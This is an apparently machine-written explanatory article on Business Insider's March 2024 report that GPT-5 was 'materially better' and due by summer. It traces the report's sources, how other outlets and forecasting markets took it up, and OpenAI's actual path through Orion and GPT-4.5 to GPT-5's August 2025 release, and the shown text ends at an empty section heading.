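# Business Insider's March 2024 report that GPT-5 was "materially better" and due by summer

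## What Business Insider reported in March 2024, and on whose word

GPT-5 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large collection of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. It was made by OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In March 2024, a story by Kali Hays and Darius Rafieyan on the news site Business Insider put the model's release around the middle of that year. They relied on unnamed sources, including a chief executive who had recently seen a version of the model and called it "materially better". Within two days, the phrase was in other outlets' headlines. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to all ChatGPT users, including free users, as Fortune (2025) reported that day.

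Readers were already waiting for a new model when the story appeared, just after the first anniversary of GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, which had come out on 14 March 2023. On the anniversary, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, predicted that AI progress would not be as slow again for some time as it had been in the past twelve months, in a post that the developer Simon Willison (2024) copied to his blog. People on the social network X tried every day to guess when the next model would arrive, according to Quartz. One clue came on 13 March, when Willison (2024), in *The Bing Cache thinks GPT-4.5 is coming*, found that a Bing search returned a link to a missing page on OpenAI's site, with a line of text announcing a "GPT-4.5 Turbo". Quartz reported that OpenAI disowned the page and denied that it had any release planned.

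OpenAI had said little about GPT-5, and technology publications disagreed about what it had said. Digital Trends' *New report says GPT-5 is coming this summer and is 'materially better'* dated the company's last official statement to April 2023, when it said it had "no plans" to train the model in the immediate future. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could get a GPT-5 upgrade as soon as this summer* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had disclosed in November 2023 that training was under way.

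### From pre-training to release

Developers build a model like GPT-5 in stages, and much of the Business Insider story turns on which stage OpenAI had reached.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Palazzolo explains in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks* that the model processes large amounts of data from the web and other sources and learns how concepts relate to one another. It does this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The training software compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next one. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage, but it is still poor at doing what a user asks. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments of its own answers, until it follows instructions and reasons more dependably.

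Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which run like finished models. A company can take a mid-training checkpoint, give it a short round of post-training and show it to outsiders while the main training continues. A customer can therefore see "GPT-5" while no final GPT-5 exists. That version may be weaker than the one the company eventually sells, and if plans change, the finished product may have a different name.

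Safety testing follows, first by the company's own staff and then through red teaming, in which employees and usually some outsiders try to make the model fail or misbehave. Engineers then correct the faults and add guardrails. Tom's Guide noted that this last step took months with GPT-4. The stages have no fixed length and can overlap, since red teamers can start work on a checkpoint. A training run can give disappointing results, and a serious fault can require more training.

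### The claims and their sources

Two people told Business Insider that GPT-5 was due in the middle of the year, possibly in the summer, without naming a day or month. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, described them as "familiar with the company", and the Ukrainian site ITC.ua called them close to it. Neither description makes clear whether they worked at OpenAI, invested in it or bought from it. Two sources are better than one, but both may have taken the date from the same internal schedule, in which case their agreement adds little. At most, they could have known when OpenAI planned to release GPT-5, because in March nobody could yet say when the model would be ready.

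According to Coinlive's summary of the story, a third person said that some enterprise customers, companies that pay for a business version of ChatGPT or for access to the models, had recently received demos of the latest model and of related improvements to ChatGPT. The existence of a separate third source is less certain than the rest of the attribution, because Coinlive is a cryptocurrency newswire that condensed the story to a paragraph, and Digital Trends credited the demos to the same two people it credited for the date. The demos themselves are better supported, because one of the people who had seen the model also spoke to the reporters.

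A chief executive supplied the story's best-known words: "It's really good, like materially better," as quoted in CGTN's *OpenAI reportedly to launch 'materially better' GPT-5 in mid-2024* (2024). OpenAI had demonstrated the model to him with use cases and data unique to his company, and Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks"* gives the same details. The two people who gave the release date did not make that judgment about quality, and as far as the contemporary accounts show, neither did any other customer.

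The chief executive had seen the model, so his is the one first-hand judgment in the story. The demonstration used his own company's data, which would have told him more about the model's use to him than stock examples. GPT-4 was an obvious point of comparison, although the quoted sentence does not name one. In business, "materially" means by enough to matter, for instance to a purchase, and a chief executive is a reasonable judge of that. But the seller ordinarily decides what a demonstration shows, and he gave no score, no example of a task that GPT-4 failed and the new model completed, and no indication of how often the new model went wrong.

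OpenAI had commercial reasons to make a good impression. Google had unveiled Gemini 1.5 a few weeks before and Anthropic had released Claude 3, as BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-5 might launch this summer with these big improvements* (2024) pointed out, so a large customer had alternatives. Voicebot, a trade site, took the previews as a sign that OpenAI would pitch the model mainly to organisations willing to pay for its most advanced products (*OpenAI Gears Up for Mid-Year Launch of GPT-5*, 2024). The chief executive's opinion may still have been sincere, but he formed it at something close to a sales meeting.

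The same man was the source for the claim about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human help. According to CGTN, he said OpenAI had "alluded to" unreleased capabilities, including the model's ability to call on agents, which the company was developing, to perform tasks autonomously. The evidence for this claim is thinner because he was passing on a hint about a future product, and nothing in the accounts suggests that he saw an agent at work.

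One source said that OpenAI was still training GPT-5. CGTN placed this person among "the people familiar with the project", which leaves open whether they were one of the two sources for the release date, while ITC.ua wrote of "another source". The whole story may therefore rest on as few as three people. OpenAI could have demonstrated a checkpoint while training continued, but the combination of a demo and ongoing training puzzled some readers at the time. Tom's Guide inferred from the demos that OpenAI had finished training and moved on to red teaming, which contradicted the source. The accounts do not make clear whether the source meant pre-training, which would have left OpenAI with most of the work still to do in March, or post-training, which would have made a summer release much more plausible.

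Hays and Rafieyan hedged the date, and the better retellings include their caveats. They reported that OpenAI had set no release date and that, once training ended, the company would test the model internally and then red-team it. One person familiar with the project said the safety tests had no specific time frame for completion and so could delay any release.

The short schedule gives these cautions more weight. From the third week of March, OpenAI had a little over three months until the end of June, and a little over six until the end of September, to finish training the model, test it, red-team it and fix any problems found. A week before the story appeared, Willison had doubted that OpenAI would release even a GPT-4.5 in June if its training data ran up to that month, because of the time the company usually spent on red teaming. His doubt applies at least as strongly to a larger model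 that was still in training. On the sources' account, a September release was conceivable, but a June release would have needed almost everything to go right.

### Altman's interview and OpenAI's response

Besides the anonymous account, readers had an on-the-record one from Altman, in a long interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman published on Monday 18 March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, the exchange on GPT-5 takes up less than a minute. Fridman asked when it was coming out, and Altman replied, "I don't know. That's the honest answer." Fridman told him to blink twice if it was that year. Altman said that OpenAI would release "an amazing new model this year" and that he did not know what the company would call it. He added that OpenAI would release many different things in the coming months and had "a lot of other important things to release first" before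 a GPT-5-like model, whatever it was called and whether it was a little better or a little worse than people expected of a GPT-5.

Tom's Guide thought that the summer date conflicted with Altman's comments. The conflict over the date alone is mild, because a chief executive can have a summer target without knowing whether his engineers will meet it, and Altman tended to avoid firm release dates, as Fortune (2025) observed the following February. The unnamed "amazing new model" could even have been the one that Business Insider's sources called GPT-5. Altman's comments about the order of releases are harder to reconcile with the sources' account. If a lot of other important things had to come first, there was little time left for GPT-5 before the summer, unless OpenAI meant to release several products in quick succession.

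Altman also said in the interview that "OpenAI is not a good company at keeping secrets" and that leaks had plagued it, which makes it more plausible that people with real knowledge of its plans were talking to reporters. He wondered, too, whether the company should release GPT-5 "in a different way". OpenAI's policy was to release models in steps to give the public time to adapt, but people still experienced each new one as a sudden leap, and he took that as a sign that the steps were too large. OpenAI might therefore split one planned model into several releases, which would make a source's date for "GPT-5" hard to match to any single product.

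Altman made a stronger claim about GPT-5's quality than the anonymous chief executive's "materially better", though Altman was predicting and the chief executive was describing something he had seen. Altman told Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" relative to where OpenAI needed to get to. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) reports that he expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

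Altman was more guarded about reasoning. He expected what he called a new paradigm, in which a model would spend more computation on harder problems, but he said OpenAI had not "cracked the code yet" on better reasoning. So when customers saw a version in early 2024, OpenAI had, by his account, not yet achieved the better reasoning that became a selling point of the model it released in 2025.

According to BGR, when Ars Technica asked OpenAI about the Business Insider story, the company had no comment, but a spokesperson supplied the passage from the Fridman interview in which Altman spoke of other releases before GPT-5. Altman gave that interview before the story came out, so he was not responding to Hays and Rafieyan's sources, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the summer date. But the company nudged readers towards a later release by choosing that passage. The passage had no bearing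 on the demos or the chief executive's opinion of them.

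## How other outlets and forecasters took up the report

Technology sites began retelling the Business Insider story on 20 March 2024, and many changed who had said what. The question *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, reproduces the story's main paragraphs. In that copy, two people give the date as mid-year, "likely during summer", and "another person familiar with the process" describes the demos. Business Insider had confirmed the identities of all three. Digital Trends wrongly credited the demos to the two people who gave the date.

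### How the claims changed

Several sites got the source of the date wrong. BGR credited it to "unnamed execs who have been able to try the new model", and a few paragraphs later called the chief executive an "employee". Tom's Guide thought the date seemed to come from companies with early access. Tech.co's *GPT-5* (2024) made the biggest error, reporting that an anonymous chief executive "claiming to have inside knowledge of OpenAI's roadmap" had said GPT-5 would launch within a few months. Business Insider's report did not attribute any date to the chief executive, but people who read only Tech.co would have thought he vouched for both the date and the model's quality.

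Some outlets also presented the one chief executive's opinion as that of several people. Leow (2024), in *GPT-5 That's 'Materially Better' Could Roll Out This Summer*, wrote of "early testers raving" and an "overwhelmingly positive" response, but quoted only that chief executive in support. Leow listed Digital Trends and TechSpot as sources alongside Business Insider, so part of the article was based on other outlets' retellings of the report. "Early testers" also appear in ZDNET's *'Materially better' GPT-5 could come to ChatGPT as early as this summer* and in an article by Çıtak (2024). Techzine's *OpenAI may launch successor to GPT-4 by the middle of this year* attributes a description of the model's built-in agents to several chief executives and places Business Insider's sources inside OpenAI.

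Referring to "testers" misdescribed the kind of evidence as well as the number of witnesses. OpenAI had demonstrated the model to a customer, but Windows Central wrote that customers "got to tinker around" with it, and Digital Trends wrote that they were testing it internally. Testers choose their own tasks and can look for failures, which a customer at a demonstration mostly cannot do. The coverage therefore made one man's favourable impression of a sales presentation look like the result of a trial by several companies.

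Other outlets both weakened and strengthened the description of GPT-5's quality. Tom's Guide wrote "materially different", which is weaker because a different model may not be better. Coinlive wrote "a quantum improvement". The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* attributed the phrase "significantly better" to the two people who gave the date, and added that GPT-4's "laziness", a common complaint among users that winter, was supposed to be gone. Neither claim is in the paragraphs that Manifold reproduces. Notebookcheck added a prediction about MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 and Google's largest Gemini model 90, and the site expected GPT-5 to beat Google's score "by some margin", but gave no source for this.

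Most outlets reported that OpenAI was still training the model and had safety tests to run, but fewer repeated the warning that the tests had no fixed time frame and could delay the release. ZDNET, Leow and Coinlive all mentioned the training and testing but left out the risk of delay, the detail most relevant to the summer date. Notebookcheck left out training and testing too, and said GPT-5 "might be just around the corner". WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Set to Unveil New and Improved GPT-5 Model for ChatGPT* (2024) changed "on track" to "ready to release", described the date as "scheduled", and called the leak an "announcement", although OpenAI had announced nothing.

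Some outlets were more careful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Prepares for Upcoming Launch of Advanced GPT-5 Model* said that OpenAI "could" introduce GPT-5 over the summer and made clear that its quotation came from a single chief executive. Digital Trends warned that safety testing could take months and that the predictions could change. BGR mixed up the sources, but it told readers that "nothing is confirmed" and asked whether "materially better" meant faster, less lazy, or less prone to making things up.

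Several outlets doubted that the summer model would be called GPT-5. Tom's Guide suggested that it "might actually be GPT-4.5 instead", because OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and because safety work on GPT-4 had taken months. The Decoder reached a similar conclusion because Altman had said other releases would come first and search engines had briefly indexed a page about GPT-4.5 Turbo. Techzine said the release could also be a large update to GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was then selling. Tech.co suggested that GPT-4.5 could come out around the summer, followed by GPT-5 in late 2024 or in 2025. OpenAI did release the two models in that order, in February and August 2025, so the outlets that doubted the name were closer to what happened than those that only allowed for a short delay.

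### What forecasters did

People had been forecasting GPT-5's arrival for a year when the report came out. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates without any betting, H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, and drew about 1,200 forecasters. A second question, lbiii's *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), opened on 28 March 2024, about a week after the Business Insider story, and drew 113. The timing suggests a connection to the story, but the second question may have been one of a planned series, since it carries the tag "Understanding AI With Timothy B. Lee", the name of a journalist's newsletter.

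The summer question on Manifold was a response to the story and had Business Insider's name in its title. It attracted 220 traders and resolved NO on 1 September 2024. Its author ruled that a GPT-4.5 would not count as GPT-5. If OpenAI dropped the numbering, the author would consider whether other releases had come first and whether the leap matched the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as Altman had said it would. The author said the main dispute online was whether the story really described an incremental update such as GPT-4.5, so the doubt that a few outlets raised was already common among people who followed the subject closely. One trader bet a little on NO, commenting, "I trust the article but a delay seems totally possible".

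On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a question on whether GPT-5 would reach the public by the end of 2024 drew 2,783 traders and about $733,000 in trading, according to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades. Its rules also excluded a GPT-4.5. A narrower question, on whether OpenAI would officially announce between April and June that it had completed GPT-5, drew 210 traders and about $76,000, also according to Struct. These totals cover the full time each question was open. They measure interest in GPT-5, and most of the money could have been on "No".

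Prices are better evidence of belief. If a share pays one dollar when GPT-5 comes out in time and it trades at 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%. One could measure the story's effect by comparing the price the day before it appeared with the price a few days later, but the trackers do not show those prices. Struct lists only the last trades, when "Yes" sold for a fraction of a cent. Orrery, another tracker, shows no price history for Polymarket's question on July to September, which also settled NO. The summer question on Manifold shows an order to buy "Yes" at 30%, but that was one person's offer of 25 units of play money.

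Earlier forecasts give a rough baseline. Late in 2023, Manifold's traders put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at about 62%, and Metaculus users' central estimate for the announcement was September 2024. In January 2024, the chance of a release before 2025 was 76% on one question. So at least two months before Hays and Rafieyan published, forecasters already expected GPT-5 in 2024, probably around September. A summer release would have been only a few months earlier than that.

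In September 2024, after the summer had passed without GPT-5, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* gave 23% to a release before January 2025, 43% to one before February and 62% to one before March. They had moved the expected date back by about half a year, which was still too early, since GPT-5 was eleven months away. By November, the chance of a release before 2025 stood at 7% on Manifold. These figures show expectations fading, but they are weak evidence of how much the report had shaped those expectations, because traders were also reacting to other models OpenAI had released since then. These were GPT-4o, a faster successor to GPT-4, and o1-preview, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. One trader asked whether o1-preview should count as GPT-5.

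### How far the story shaped expectations

The story plausibly made people expect a large improvement soon. Altman had just told Fridman that he did not know when GPT-5 would come out, and BGR contrasted that answer with the story, which it said "provides an actual release window". In mid-2024, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates GPT-5 as a "significant leap forward"* said that GPT-5 was in early development with a lot of work left to do, but its next line still cited a report suggesting it could arrive in the summer. In November, Manifold still listed the Business Insider story among its OpenAI news, on the same page as the 7% chance. Tech.co's claim that the news had "sent the internet into a frenzy" is weaker evidence, because the same article uses that phrase about Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

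The other view is that the story added to rumour and promotion already under way. On 27 March 2023, the software entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) posted on Twitter that he had "been told" GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board. He soon added that this was not a consensus inside OpenAI, only that "non zero people there" believed it. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* included that qualification but opened by saying that OpenAI was expected to roll out GPT-5 later in 2023. Windows Central's *Get ready for the next big thing in chatting*, based on a BGR article about Chen's posts, also reported the end of training as a release at the end of the year.

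Coverage of the new rumour then repeated the old one. Digital Trends printed Chen's post in its article on the Business Insider story and wrote of "reports that training had already been completed in 2023". Chen had passed on a schedule, but a year later the article presented it as something that had happened, while also reporting, correctly, that OpenAI was still training the model. The errors of March 2024 were therefore part of an established habit among writers of treating a stage of development as a release and a plan as an event.

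Altman himself was the most persistent source of high expectations. Notebookcheck reported that in February 2024 he told an audience in the United Arab Emirates that GPT-5 would be smarter, faster and multimodal (able to handle images and other media as well as text). On 14 March, days before the Business Insider story, he told Korean media that he did not know the release date but that GPT-5 would make "great progress" in reasoning, according to Thompson, who keeps a log of statements about the model.

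He made his case at greater length at Stanford University on 24 April, where more than a thousand people queued for a seat, according to The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks AI development and society* (2024). In Stanford eCorner's transcript, *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), the host asks what excites him most about the coming "ChatGPT 5". Altman replied that he did not know yet, but could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4. He expected it to improve generally, not just in one subject or test, and expected GPT-6 to improve on it again, saying "we are not near the top of this curve". He called GPT-4 by far "the dumbest model" his listeners would have to use from then on. He gave no release date. As in the Fridman interview, he leaned towards smaller and more frequent releases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea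 of one great leap.

The talk came a month after the story, so it cannot explain why people were excited in March, but it does show that Altman was raising hopes himself. "Materially better" is a weaker claim than "a lot smarter", and weaker still than Chen's claim about AGI. The story therefore probably added little to expectations about the size of the improvement, beyond a customer's word that some of what Altman promised already existed. It probably had a larger effect on the expected date. Forecasters loosely expected a release in 2024, but Business Insider told the wider public it was due by summer, and several outlets repeated this without the warning about delay.

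Market prices could test only the part of this judgment about the date, because none of these questions asked traders to bet on how good GPT-5 would be. Even a complete price record would be hard to interpret, because the Fridman interview and the Business Insider story came out within about two days of each other and gave opposite signals about the release date. If the price stayed flat that week, traders might have ignored both, or the two effects might have cancelled out. Only prices from the hours between them would show the story's separate effect.

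## Was the summer date a false rumour or a plan that slipped?

OpenAI released GPT-5 about sixteen and a half months after the Business Insider story and more than ten months after the summer of 2024 ended. The reported date may have been wrong from the start, it may have accurately described a plan that failed, or OpenAI may have released the model roughly on time under another name. A failed plan fits the evidence best, but by the time the story appeared, OpenAI was probably already too far behind to meet the date.

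### The case for each explanation

The best reason to think the date was wrong from the start is how long OpenAI took to release GPT-4 after training it. In September 2024, Altman told an audience at the University of Michigan that training had finished on about 2 August 2022, according to the transcript in Sozai's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses the future of generative AI*, and the company released the model more than seven months later. One of Business Insider's sources said GPT-5 was still in training. Even if that training had ended on the day the story appeared, the same interval would have put the release around the start of November. If the date was wrong from the start, the people who gave it had confused GPT-5 with another product or repeated a hopeful sales line, and Altman was the better guide when he told Fridman that many other releases would come first.

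Business Insider's sources said only that OpenAI was on track in March, and a real schedule can still slip. The best evidence that such a schedule existed is the Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), published nine months later. Its sources said that Microsoft had expected to see the new model around mid-2024, which PYMNTS also reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and closest partner, so it had good reason to follow the schedule. If Microsoft did expect the model then, Business Insider's sources had not invented the summer date.

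The model due by summer may have been released under another name. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and launched o1 on 12 September, in the last days of summer. Altman had promised Fridman an "amazing new model" that year without knowing its name, and Kowatek's *Sam Altman lays out roadmap for OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 model* says this was probably GPT-4o or o1. Altman also told the Michigan audience that OpenAI had "thought at one point" of calling o1 GPT-5, although the name did not fit perfectly.

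### From Arrakis to the training run of May 2024

In May 2023, Altman told the US Congress that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months, which surprised the AI critic Gary Marcus (*What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*). OpenAI was working on another model at the time, code-named Arrakis. The Information, a technology news site, reported that engineers had begun it in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that OpenAI had scrapped it by mid-2023 because it ran less efficiently than expected.

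The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* gives more detail from that report. Arrakis had a partly "sparse" design, which uses only part of the model's network for any given input, and OpenAI wanted it to match GPT-4 at a lower cost. The design did well in early tests but failed in the larger model. The team spent a month on fixes before the company's leaders ended the project. That October, Fortune noted that the failure disappointed some Microsoft executives, who had hoped Arrakis would show that OpenAI could produce large models quickly.

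Seetharaman's sources gave Arrakis a larger role. They described a run that OpenAI started in mid-2023, partly to test a new design for Orion, the model it then meant to release as GPT-5. The run went so slowly that a bigger one would have taken too long and cost too much. The two accounts differ on the purpose and timing of Arrakis. The Information reported that OpenAI dropped the project at about the time Seetharaman's sources said the run began. Their sources may have known different parts of the same work. In both accounts, OpenAI's first attempt at a new large model after GPT-4 had failed before the end of 2023, well before anyone spoke to Business Insider.

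The "GPT-4.5 Turbo" page that search engines indexed in March 2024 is weak evidence for a mid-year release. Willison recorded that it advertised a model that could take in 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and had information on events up to June 2024. June was still in the future, so the page could not have described a finished model. It also doesn't match the GPT-4.5 that OpenAI released in 2025, whose information stopped at October 2023, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Someone may have drafted the page for a planned summer product, which would support the idea of a renamed model, but the date could equally have been a placeholder or a mistake.

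The timing of Orion's main training run is the strongest evidence against the summer date. According to Seetharaman's sources, OpenAI spent the first few months of 2024 on smaller runs to build confidence in a new attempt with better data. Its researchers felt ready for a large run only by May, and they expected it to last through November. OpenAI's 28 May announcement, *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee* (2024), supports this timeline, stating that the company "has recently begun training its next frontier model". OpenAI did not name the model, and a news report in HITB's *OpenAI training its next major AI model, forms new safety committee* (2024) noted that nobody outside the company knew whether it was GPT-5 or a step beyond it.

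OpenAI's engineers later gave compatible dates. In a company video about GPT-4.5, they recalled starting the project "two years ago or so", about a year before the training run, according to Deciphr AI's summary, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the project began around spring 2023 and the run around spring 2024.

In March 2024, OpenAI was probably still testing its recipe for Orion in small training runs. Its researchers expected the main run alone to take about six months, so even an immediate start would have left almost no time for safety tests before the end of September. The source who told Business Insider that GPT-5 was in training may have meant the smaller runs. The people who gave the date may have been repeating a target that OpenAI set before Arrakis failed and had not yet corrected for its customers and partners.

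Microsoft's expectation fits an outdated target, but it does not fully confirm Business Insider's report. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Microsoft expected "to see" the model around mid-2024. This could mean that Microsoft expected to receive the model by then, with a public release later. Both news organisations relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may have been the same people. By December, the press had already reported the mid-2024 date, so a source could have picked it up there.

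### Whether GPT-4o or o1 was the promised model

GPT-4o fits the reported schedule better than Orion does. It came out eight weeks after the story, so OpenAI must have been finishing it in March, and a mid-May launch is close to "mid-year". But OpenAI did not treat it as the next generation. Two weeks after the announcement, the company said it had only just begun training its next frontier model. Tom's Guide's *Is OpenAI scrapping GPT-5?* describes a slide OpenAI presented after GPT-4o's launch, which put "today" between the GPT-4 era and "GPT-Next".

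OpenAI made larger claims for o1. Altman called it a paradigm shift and compared it to GPT-4, according to the University of Michigan (2024). He told the same audience that better reasoning would start to make AI agents possible, and the chief executive quoted by Business Insider had mentioned agents too. Yet o1 builds on GPT-4o, as *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* explains, and OpenAI was still training a larger pre-trained model when o1 came out. If Business Insider's sources had that larger model in mind, o1's September release was a coincidence.

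### Orion falls short

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit at the end of October 2024, Altman indicated that OpenAI had no plans to release anything that could count as GPT-5 that year, according to Data Phoenix's paraphrase. The Information quotes his explanation: "we are prioritizing shipping o1 and its successors". He added that limited computing resources made it hard to launch many things at once.

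The Information reported a less flattering reason in November. According to The Decoder's account of the report, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it did not reliably beat GPT-4 at programming. It could also cost more to run. OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training data. Orion fell short of what Altman had told Fridman to expect in March, which was a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

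Seetharaman's December article reported that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, and that each time new problems arose and the model fell short of what researchers had hoped. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. After the 2024 run started, researchers found that its data was less varied than they had thought, a problem the smaller runs had not revealed. They had spent too much to start again, so they looked for more data while training continued. OpenAI also hired people to write new software and solve mathematics problems for Orion to learn from, which was slow work. At best, the model outperformed OpenAI's existing products, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

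In a public roadmap in February 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would next release GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally", and that GPT-5 would follow. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the roadmap and adds that, according to two former OpenAI employees, the company had first meant Orion to be GPT-5. Altman confirmed that Orion became GPT-4.5, but the claim that it was once meant to be GPT-5 still depends on anonymous sources. When Kahn asked whether OpenAI had been unable to build a GPT model good enough to call GPT-5, a spokesperson replied only that the company remained focused on improving both its GPT and reasoning models.

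GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) called it the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet", and Fortune (2025) put its price for developers at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o. If Orion was the model Business Insider's sources had heard about, it reached the public about eight months after mid-2024. That is a serious delay, but much shorter than the thirteen months to GPT-5's release.

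### Why the name matters

OpenAI's executives decided which model would be GPT-5, so anyone forecasting its release date also had to guess which model they would give the name. Seetharaman reported that they would judge whether a model was smart enough for it largely on gut feeling, or "vibes". The name itself was also uncertain, as The Information wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI might move future GPT models into the "o" family now that it could build reasoning into them.

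In the video about GPT-4.5, which Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI engineer gave a more exact rule. He or she said that each whole number in the GPT series had by convention meant a hundredfold increase. Half a number then means a tenfold increase, because two tenfold steps make a hundredfold one. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* estimates that GPT-4.5 may have used about ten times as much computation as its predecessor, which would fit the rule. This counts somewhat against the former employees' account, since a team that planned a tenfold step should have expected to call the result GPT-4.5 from the start.

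But the executives must have been free to ignore the rule, because the model they did call GPT-5 did not fit it. They had also considered giving the name to o1. If they had, GPT-5 would have come out in September 2024, and many people would have said that Business Insider was right, even though the software would have been the same.

### The GPT-5 of 2025 was a different model

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first model in the series trained with less computation than the one before it. The estimate covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, and OpenAI has not published the exact figures.

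Epoch AI's explanation is a change in training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made additional post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get equal performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

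OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have needed more experiments, data and time than the company had while Anthropic's models were consistently ahead of its own at coding, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. In December 2024, OpenAI published impressive test results for the AI behind its reasoning model o3, but The Information reported that most of the gains disappeared when researchers turned it into a version that could chat with customers. Altman's roadmap made combining the GPT and reasoning lines a central aim of GPT-5.

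Glenn Lockwood saw the older strategy at Microsoft, where he helped support the training of a massive model on a giant cluster. He recounts in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) that Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had built a huge supercomputer specifically to train GPT-4's successor. OpenAI used the machine's full capacity to train an enormous model, which Lockwood says "wasn't very good". The dates and description identify this model as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI deprecated in April 2025 and shut down in July, a month before GPT-5 came out. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine, though he admits that his talk mixes fact with extrapolation and opinion. OpenAI's staff were more positive about GPT-4.5, and said in their video that people liked it much more than they had expected.

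Lockwood and Epoch AI disagree about whether very large training runs have a future, but their accounts of this period are consistent. In early 2024, OpenAI was preparing to make GPT-4's successor by pre-training a much larger model on a new machine. The GPT-5 it released in 2025 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5 and depended on post-training methods that became widely important only after the summer of 2024. Nobody could have seen that model in March 2024. OpenAI replaced the plan that Business Insider's sources described, rather than finishing it a year late.

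### What the chief executive could have seen

If OpenAI had not begun Orion's main run, the chief executive who called GPT-5 "materially better" must have seen something else. The dates make a checkpoint from that run unlikely. Employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, according to Gülen (2024), in *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges*, while *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* puts the figure at a quarter. If the run lasted from May to November, that would have taken five to seven weeks, so Orion would have matched GPT-4 between about mid-June and mid-July, months after the demonstration. The chief executive could still have seen a model from one of the smaller runs of early 2024, but OpenAI made those to test its methods, and they were less likely to produce something better than GPT-4.

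A model from the Arrakis period would fit his remarks about agents. FeltSteam, an online leaker whom The Decoder cites, had said that Arrakis was suitable as an autonomous agent and planned for release in 2024. The Decoder also thought that OpenAI might reuse the work in other models. But Arrakis had missed its target of only matching GPT-4, and OpenAI would have had little reason to show it to a large customer months after abandoning it.

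An early GPT-4o fits the timing best, because OpenAI was about to release it. The demos reportedly included improvements to ChatGPT as well as a new model, and a customer who saw an unnamed successor to GPT-4 might have called it GPT-5. An early o1 is also possible. On its launch day, Altman spoke of people who had not been "staring at this every day for the last year", which implies that some of his staff had been. That is hard to reconcile with his remark to Fridman in March that OpenAI had not yet cracked better reasoning.

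The demonstration may have run on GPT-4 rather than a new model. OpenAI used data from the chief executive's own company, and engineers can make GPT-4 much more useful to a business by training it further on the firm's documents or by supplying the relevant ones with each question. A chief executive who had used only the standard version could sincerely have found the result materially better. This explanation requires that he misunderstood what he was seeing or that OpenAI misled him. He did say that OpenAI had alluded to features it had not yet released.

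No public evidence shows which of these candidates OpenAI demonstrated. The date of the demonstration or the name OpenAI's staff used for the model at the time would narrow the list, but the accounts of the story include neither.

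## Was GPT-5 "materially better"?

The chief executive's verdict shows only that a likely buyer was impressed by a seller's demonstration, with no tasks or scores for anyone else to check. There is much more evidence about the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025. That model was far better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but only modestly better than o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier. The chief executive probably saw a different model, so these later results can't settle whether he was right about the one he saw.

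### What a demonstration can show

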